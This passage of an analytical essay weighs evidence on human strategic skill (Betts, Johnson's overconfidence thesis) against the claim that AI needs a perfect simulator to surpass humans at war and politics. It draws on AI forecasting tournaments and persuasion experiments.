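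Several of the other doubts concern faults that a government can reduce but probably not remove. Hidden motives matter less if a leader has to defend the plan to colleagues who do not share them. Mental limits matter less if the plan is simple. Civilian leaders can check whether the army is pursuing the political aim or its own measures of progress. Changing aims during a war may be sensible if the war has taken more lives or money than expected, or it may be an excuse for continuing.

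Compromise is harder to fix because it is how democracies normally settle disagreements. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, observed that a short jump is easier than a long one, but nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch begins by jumping halfway. This also limits the case for hedging. Holding a reserve division between two ports makes sense because it can still reach either one, but half an invasion force may be too small to win and large enough that losing it would be dangerous.

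Betts concludes that the prospects for carrying out a particular strategy successfully are weak at best, but he describes several situations in which strategy can work. He does not recommend giving it up, because a government that fights without a strategy has no reason to think that the killing will achieve anything. He has also advised against preventive wars, in which a state attacks now to avoid a worse war later. The forecasting evidence makes that advice easy to defend, because the case for a preventive war depends on a long-range political forecast.

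Later writers have reached similar positions. According to Classics of Strategy, a site on strategic thought, Lawrence Freedman's history of the subject contains a good deal of scepticism, and Hal Brands considers grand strategy extremely difficult but essential to attempt. Betts (2021) returned to the question in *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?*, whose subtitle refers to the "grandiosity" of grand strategy.

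His essay weakens the belief that strategists usually achieve what they plan. It does less to weaken the belief that some strategists are better than others, because the enemy faces the same confusion. If most plans fail, a leader whose plans fail less often, or with smaller losses, may have a great advantage.

### Can overconfidence help?

Dominic Johnson, who ran the experiment on overconfidence and fictional diamond disputes, argues in *Strategic Instincts* that cognitive biases can give leaders a competitive edge, especially when events are unpredictable and information is poor. If he is right, poor predictions could even accompany good strategy.

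The theory behind this is error management. *Leveraging evolved instincts* (Blumstein, 2021), a biologist's review of the book, explains it with a smoke detector. People accept alarms set off by burnt toast because missing a real fire would be far worse. If a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should sound whenever the chance of fire exceeds 1 percent, and nearly all its alarms may be false. Johnson argues that evolution shaped human biases in a similar way.

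Johnson applies the idea to three biases. He argues that overconfidence increases ambition and resolve and helps deter rivals. His main example is Washington, whose belief in himself kept a failing rebellion going. The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's actions by their motives and one's own by circumstances. It makes leaders quick to suspect a threat, and Johnson thinks Chamberlain went wrong with Hitler by resisting this bias. Johnson argues that the third bias, favouring one's own group over outsiders, helped Americans fight together against Japan, though Blumstein also reports that similar feelings on the Japanese side prolonged the war and helped make atrocities possible.

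The main objection is that the losing sides in Johnson's examples had the same biases. The British leaders who fought Washington were overconfident too. Johnson replies that their overconfidence was different, since they dismissed the Americans and failed to press their advantage, while their commanders in the field lacked confidence. That may be true, but if overconfidence can explain both the victory and the defeat, Johnson needs to specify beforehand which kind will help. He limits his claim to biases "in the right context", so the theory is useful only to the extent that it identifies that context.

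Historians also disagree about what Washington did well. Ricks credits his willingness to change. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *George Washington’s Military Genius*, Dave Palmer presents him as aggressive and imaginative, while other historians see a commander of limited ability who won by avoiding defeat. One victory is not enough to show which account is right, particularly since French troops and ships did so much to bring it about.

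The smoke detector analogy also has a theoretical problem, because it justifies acting on small risks but not believing that they are large. Firefighters can answer every alarm without believing that most alarms mean a fire. People who judge a risk accurately, but act even when it is small, are just as cautious and can also notice when the danger has passed.

A false belief can serve a leader better than an accurate one when other people respond to it. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10 to each, and a war would do 8 worth of damage to each. A challenger with a 30 percent chance of winning would lose 5 on average by fighting. But if the rival gives way half the time, issuing the challenge is worth 2.5 on average. A leader who wrongly thinks he would win the war will issue the challenge. So will a leader who knows his chances and is willing to bluff, and the overconfident leader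 does better only if the rival can tell a bluff from conviction. Likewise, when soldiers fight harder because their general seems certain, an overconfident general does better than one who fakes certainty only if the soldiers can tell the difference.

If the rival is equally sure of itself and never gives way, the challenger loses 5 on average. Friedman points to this danger when he warns that overconfidence makes international politics less stable. Johnson emphasised it in an earlier book, *Overconfidence and War*, where he concluded, according to Publishers Weekly's review, that overconfidence leads states into wars much more often than not. His two books are compatible, because the confidence that helps an army endure a war may also have caused the war.

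Johnson also accepts that a bias can fail when conditions differ from those in which it evolved. He cites the invasion of Iraq as a case of overconfidence going wrong, because the coalition won the battles but badly underestimated the difficulty of making peace. Modern states often face such unfamiliar conditions. So although his argument is a good reason not to treat every bias as a strategic weakness, it gives little reason to want a leader who misjudges the odds.

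### Skill, resources and luck

A skeptic of human strategists could accept all this and still object that winners may simply be richer, more numerous, better armed or luckier, and that beating a much weaker opponent doesn't show skill. Technology strengthens this objection in modern war. Watts notes that attacking a defended target takes far less skill with guided missiles than with a large formation of piloted aircraft, so a successful strike may be weak evidence of the attackers' skill.

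To meet the objection, researchers would need to compare generals' results with those expected from resources alone. Suppose a force with twice the other side's numbers wins 75 percent of battles. A general who wins 70 percent with the larger force has done slightly worse than expected, while one who wins 45 percent with the smaller force has done much better than the expected 25 percent. If the second general keeps beating expectations in later battles and with different troops, luck and equipment become poor explanations. Few generals fight enough battles for such a test, so it is more likely to reveal differences between whole armies or systems of training than between individual generals.

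Leaders' deaths from illness or accident offer another test, because the country keeps its population, wealth and geography, and the timing usually has little to do with how well the country was doing. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used such deaths to study economic growth and found that growth changed afterwards, mainly in autocracies. This suggests that individual leaders can make a difference, but it does not show that the successful ones were good strategists, since a leader can also affect growth by luck or through habits that happened to suit the moment.

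War games allow closer control. Duplicate bridge removes most of the luck of the deal by giving the same cards to players at many tables and comparing those who held the same hands. An army could likewise give several teams of planners the same forces against the same opponents, then have the teams change sides. Teams that consistently did better than the others with both the stronger and the weaker force would have shown skill at the game. To learn whether that skill carries over to war, researchers would have to check whether the same officers later did better in free-play exercises or real operations.

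Adjusting for resources can also hide skill, because acquiring them is part of strategy. France's help was among Washington's greatest material advantages, and American diplomats had worked hard to get it. A study that compared only the armies at Yorktown would treat the French fleet as luck. The fair baseline for a general who takes over a campaign is the force he inherits, while for a head of government it is the country's position when she takes office, before she has won any new allies.

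## What this means for the argument that AI would need a simulator

Human strategists are skilled at some tasks and poor at others, so both sides of the dispute about AI can find examples that support their view. How much those examples prove depends on what each side claims.

### The arguments as premises

The simulator objection has three premises:

1. Programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman at games by practising millions of times in a perfect simulator.
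2. War and politics have no such simulator.
3. Without one, no learner can become much better at war and politics than humans already are.

If all three claims are true, AI will not become superhuman at war or politics. Someone who accepts only the first two can still conclude that AlphaZero's success is weak evidence of how AI would do at war, which is most of what Lee argued at Understanding AI.

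The reply from human strategists also has three premises:

1. Some humans are good at war and politics.
2. They became good without a perfect simulator.
3. An AI system could learn from the kinds of experience that taught them.

The doubt about human skill is an argument against the claim that some humans are good at these things:

1. People become skilled only at tasks with valid cues, enough practice and good feedback.
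2. Many tasks in war and politics lack at least one of these.
3. Humans are therefore unlikely to be skilled at those tasks.

Even if human strategists were excellent, their example would show only that a learner can reach their level without a perfect simulator. The objection is that AI would need one to go well beyond that level. Answering it fully requires the further claim that a machine would learn more than people do from the same experience.

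### If humans are poor strategists

People show little sign of skill in most long-range political forecasts, in choosing between professional campaign messages or in deciding whether to go to war, so these tasks provide no examples to support the reply. Tasks such as everyday political bargaining still provide some, because people probably learn from dealing with the same colleagues repeatedly.

Losing its example weakens the reply but does not prove the objection. People may have failed to learn a task because nothing could learn it, or because they lacked the memory, patience or data. For decades, biologists could not reliably predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, learned to do so from shapes that laboratories had already measured, without playing against itself. A reader at Understanding AI attributed AlphaFold's success to real-world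 data, and added that such data do not exist for most future uses of AI. This is a better version of the objection, because a learner needs enough results to learn from, and a simulator is only one way to get them.

Human weakness at strategy also lowers the standard an AI system has to beat. By Richard Ned Lebow's count, states that started wars after 1945 achieved their aims 26 percent of the time. An adviser that raised the figure to 35 percent would be superhuman, even though most of the wars would still fail to achieve their aims. If humans are poor strategists, it is harder to argue that AI could not surpass them, unless no person or machine could do much better.

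### Topgun and the objection

The clearest case of people becoming good at combat supports the objection, because US Navy crews improved through Topgun's mock dogfights. But to build even this simulation, the instructors had to know how enemy MiGs turned and how their pilots fought, which they could not have worked out from first principles. Lee argues more generally that people must collect data from the world before they can simulate it.

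At this level machines can practise too. In a 2020 DARPA contest, a program trained in simulation beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real pilot often does not, so the result does not show that it would have won in the air. But the physics of flight is well understood and a fight lasts minutes, so engineers can find and correct such flaws in the simulation. The objection is much stronger for campaigns and decisions to go to war, because nobody knows how to simulate a foreign government's reactions, and nobody can check such a simulation against repeated trials.

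### Limits in the environment

If humans are poor at a task because the world is too unpredictable, every other learner will be poor at it too. Barak and Edelman take roughly this view of long-term strategy, and expect that greater ability helps only up to some time horizon.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two imaginary firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could check whether the share rose. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that nobody could check step by step, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of possible replies. They doubt that such plans would survive the chance events of real life, so they expect the AI chief executive to have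 little advantage, if any.

Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7, and doctors 1.2. They infer that jobs with longer horizons reward intelligence less. The scores are weak evidence for this, because they show whom boards and voters chose, not whether cleverer leaders would have done better. Barak and Edelman answer that companies would hire cleverer executives if they benefited from doing so. But they also say that nobody can confidently judge a long-term strategy before someone has carried it out. If so, a board could easily fail to notice that a cleverer executive would have done better.

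The argument that AI would need a simulator is stronger when it concerns learning. Suppose a learner gets a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete about 60 percent of plans with 10 steps but only 0.6 percent of plans with 100, so on long plans it will hardly ever get a reward to learn from. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which a government can't do after an invasion.

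In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation matters, but expect this to happen in few real tasks. They argue that in many others, most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance, and trained people already perform almost as well as possible.

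If the best use of all the available information gives an event a probability p, the irreducible error is p × (1 − p), the lowest Brier score any forecaster can expect. For a 70 percent chance, that is 0.21. A forecaster who says 80 percent can expect a score of 0.22, so perfect judgement would improve on it by only 0.01. But nobody knows the best possible p for an election or a war, so the only way to find out whether people are near the limit is to try to beat them.

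Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that allow such a test. They say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so neither prediction covers war directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why learning from real life is slow. AlphaZero improved through self-play in hours, whereas self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle over two decades, because each stage had to be safe enough for real roads. Knowledge about societies may require experiments on people and organisations, and they think governments should not let AI developers run these freely, a limit that faster computers would not remove.

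The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply a related argument to war in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions from data, but an organisation also needs judgement to act on those predictions, because it must decide which outcomes matter and how much. Data and agreed goals are available at a supply depot, which has records of past demand and where everyone wants the parts to arrive. Both may be lacking when a government decides whether to escalate a war, since it may have little relevant data, some of which the enemy has faked, and its ministers may disagree about what the war is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make people more important in war, and expect rivals to attack each other's data.

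Poor data also handicaps human strategists, so it is no reason to expect them to stay ahead of machines. Disagreement about aims is a separate problem, because even perfect predictions of what each policy would achieve would not settle how many lives a province is worth.

### Limits in the learner

Humans may do badly at a task because of how they learn and judge. Kahneman and Klein say that simple algorithms beat people where cues are weak, largely by using the cues consistently. They say algorithms also do better in highly predictable settings, such as automated airport transport, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. So other learners may do well in an environment where people do badly, although weak cues still limit how accurate any learner can be.

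Such algorithms need many similar cases, which wars rarely provide. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are less restricted because they learn from text on almost every subject. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and that future models will probably train on about a trillion. At that rate, a worker would need 500,000 years to take in a trillion tokens, though Barak and Edelman give the figure as 5 million. A model trained on accounts of thousands of crises might detect weak patterns that no historian could, but it might also learn the mistakes that historians share.

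Readers of Barak and Edelman's essay raised two objections to the environmental view. One wrote that an AI system needs to find only one kind of elaborate plan that gives it a large advantage, so the essay would have to show that no such plan exists. Barak and Edelman don't have to show this, because they claim only that such an advantage is unlikely. Another reader questioned their treatment of science and engineering as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. This example shows that a long horizon alone need not make intelligence useless, but it doesn't show that long plans succeed in politics, which has opponents and accidents that mathematics lacks.

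There is also evidence that better forecasters can see further ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites research by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Much of the ordinary forecasters' error at 60 days must therefore have come from the forecasters themselves. The finding does not show whether an even better forecaster could do as well 600 days ahead.

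### AI against the best forecasters

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, proposes using their prediction about forecasting as a test. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, people may be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but if it keeps improving, they were not. He expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

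Professional forecasters have beaten AI systems in the best-controlled comparisons so far. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a team of its professionals and a team of the best AI systems the same questions in four quarterly tournaments between July 2024 and June 2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, the professionals won all four, and luck was an unlikely explanation for three of the wins. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals were still ahead in the January to April 2026 tournament.

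The gap has been closing, at least for single models. In May 2026 the best one trailed the professionals by about 16 points on Metaculus's scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, two OpenAI models released 18 months apart. In February Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the professionals by the middle of 2027. The projection extends a straight line and covers models given one standard prompt. Specialist firms add software that makes a model search for evidence, forecast a question several times and average the results. In one tournament, this software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

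Specialist systems have done better against open competition. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions. In the spring 2026 cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second, and a system from the firm Preseen came third. In the summer cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. It was the first time an AI system had won, and forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of that at 15 percent. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

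This is an achievement, but one cup is a poor measure of who is best. The Preseen system that came third in the spring was 40th partway through the summer. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The questions also covered a broader range of subjects than Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, including the price of oil and an outbreak of hantavirus, and the contest covered only about four months.

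The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger comparison called ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and computers generate others from databases on subjects such as political violence and share prices. In October 2025 superforecasters were ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

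Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute must use statistics to compare them with models that answered other questions later. This weakness is serious and grows with time. But a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that the benchmark compares single models with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A median removes much of the error of individuals, so a model that matches it may be better than most of the people in the crowd.

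*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) gives another reason for caution. On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which is an estimate of the probability. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price on these questions. None, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly done better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. So on these questions, parity between people and machines may mean only that neither can improve on the market. The price may be close to the best estimate anyone could make, or the test may be too small to detect a modest advantage.

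Some AI developers have made money by betting against such prices. One of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is hard to explain if market prices are always close to the limit. But software can search hundreds of markets every week for carelessly set prices, so the profit does not require great foresight on any one question. Traders who lost money are also less likely to make the news.

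Speed seems to explain much of AI's progress. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in half an hour AI can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people, because it lacks what they learn by living. But he now considers such judgement less important to forecasting, since people often rely on it only because a proper analysis would take too long. If he is right, some of the error that looked irreducible arose because nobody had time to read the evidence.

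These results do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their prediction allows AI to equal the best humans. To refute it, AI would have to keep a clear lead on geopolitical questions over teams of the best forecasters, who may use automated tools themselves. In an experiment with 991 people, one such tool, an assistant built on the older model GPT-4 Turbo, improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent.

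The results are more damaging to the simulator objection. Language models came to rival very good human forecasters on questions a few months ahead by learning from text and reading the news, without a perfect simulator of the world.

### Practising on the past

Forecasting systems can also get repeated practice on the same past event, whereas people cannot honestly forecast an event once they know its outcome. A developer can give a model only the information that was available before an election, score its forecast, change its instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt.

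Developers can use the same method to train the model itself. The model forecasts thousands of questions with known answers, and a program adjusts it towards forecasts that score well. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes several attempts. Foresight-32B, a fairly small model trained this way, had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions held out of its training. A model about seven times its size, without the training, scored 0.211. Mantic, a British firm, trained an open model from OpenAI and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where higher is better. That made it about as good as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

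This helps with the slow feedback that makes long-range forecasting hard to learn. The proliferation specialist who answered Tetlock's questions in 1997 had to wait 25 years for the last results, but a model that had read nothing written after 1997 could receive all the results in an afternoon.

Keeping the answers away from the model is difficult. Most models have been trained on text about the events they are supposed to forecast, and telling them to ignore it does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited in the review, found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models were told to act as if they did not know the outcomes. Search engines can also return pages written after the event. Kapoor and Narayanan found serious methodological errors in machine-learning models of civil war, as Kapoor recalled on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. A high score on past wars is therefore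 weak evidence of forecasting skill until the system has also forecast some future wars.

The past is also a poor substitute for a simulator when the task is to choose an action. A forecaster's prediction usually has no effect on the event, so any forecast can be checked against the recorded outcome. A strategist's choice changes what happens, so the record shows only the result of the choice that was made. We know what followed MacArthur's advance to the Yalu, but if a program recommends stopping at the 38th parallel, there is no record of what would have followed. There are also thousands of past forecasting questions, but only about a hundred wars between states since 1816.

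### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is closer to strategy than forecasting is, because the persuader chooses actions and another person responds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The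 debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching was part of a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters had eight hours to argue with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. This is far better feedback than campaign professionals normally get. The debaters then used 54 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. This does not show that longer practice would fail, because eight hours is a short time to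 change a skill that took them almost nine years on average to develop.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI was winning. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage came mainly from how much it could write.

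These results contradict the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. The uncoached debaters had only about two thirds of the AI's effect. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster but think speed is irrelevant to most tasks, whereas here it accounted for most of the AI's advantage. But their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing someone's opinion on policy does not test that.

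Another of the experiments is a little closer to that prediction. AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI systems were more than three times as effective. But people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test of this kind. Persuading an official to reveal a secret, or a soldier to surrender a strong position, might be far harder.

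The systems were general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, using a strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. Their makers may have used people's reactions in training, but nobody had a perfect simulator of the British public. For short text conversations, this is good evidence against the premise that a learner needs such a simulator to become much better than humans.

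### Short tasks and long campaigns

Researchers could score results quickly in both forecasting and persuasion. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The persuasion experiments measured opinions as soon as a conversation ended. A military campaign or a struggle for power can last for years, and the people involved may never agree on who did well.

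Neither task has an opponent who adapts. Oil prices do not change to spoil a system's forecast, and nobody in the persuasion experiments was arguing for the other side. In a real campaign, a party losing voters to a rival's chatbot would probably use its own. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expresses a similar worry about states, saying he is a little scared that Russia or China may have better systems.

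A small advantage in short tasks could still matter in a long campaign if it lasted. Suppose a campaign succeeds only if its planners make ten correct judgements in a row, and good human planners get each one right 80 percent of the time. Their campaign would succeed about 11 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an AI system that gets each judgement right 85 percent of the time. But if the enemy worked out the system's methods after three judgements, and the system's accuracy then fell to 80 percent, its campaign would succeed only 13 percent of the time. Forecasting tournaments measure the advantage at the start, but not how quickly an opponent could remove it.

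Strategists also need to know how their choices would affect events, such as how sending missiles would change the chance of a ceasefire. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones such as "Will there be a ceasefire by June?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that this test is about a year old, and that experts think AI has improved since but still trails the best superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. Governments may send missiles mainly in wars that are already going badly, so a ceasefire could be less likely when they send them, even if the missiles help bring one about.

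One way to practise such choices might be to have language models play the other side. In Green and Armstrong's studies, role-play by novices predicted the outcomes of real conflicts much better than experts did, and models could repeat such a game thousands of times. A reader at Understanding AI similarly suggested having one model act as game master for another, but worried that the game master might learn how people behave from novels and films. A strategist trained against it could then become very good at defeating governments that behave as they do in fiction. To check for this, researchers would have to compare its games with real disputes whose outcomes the model did not know, and very few major wars would qualify.
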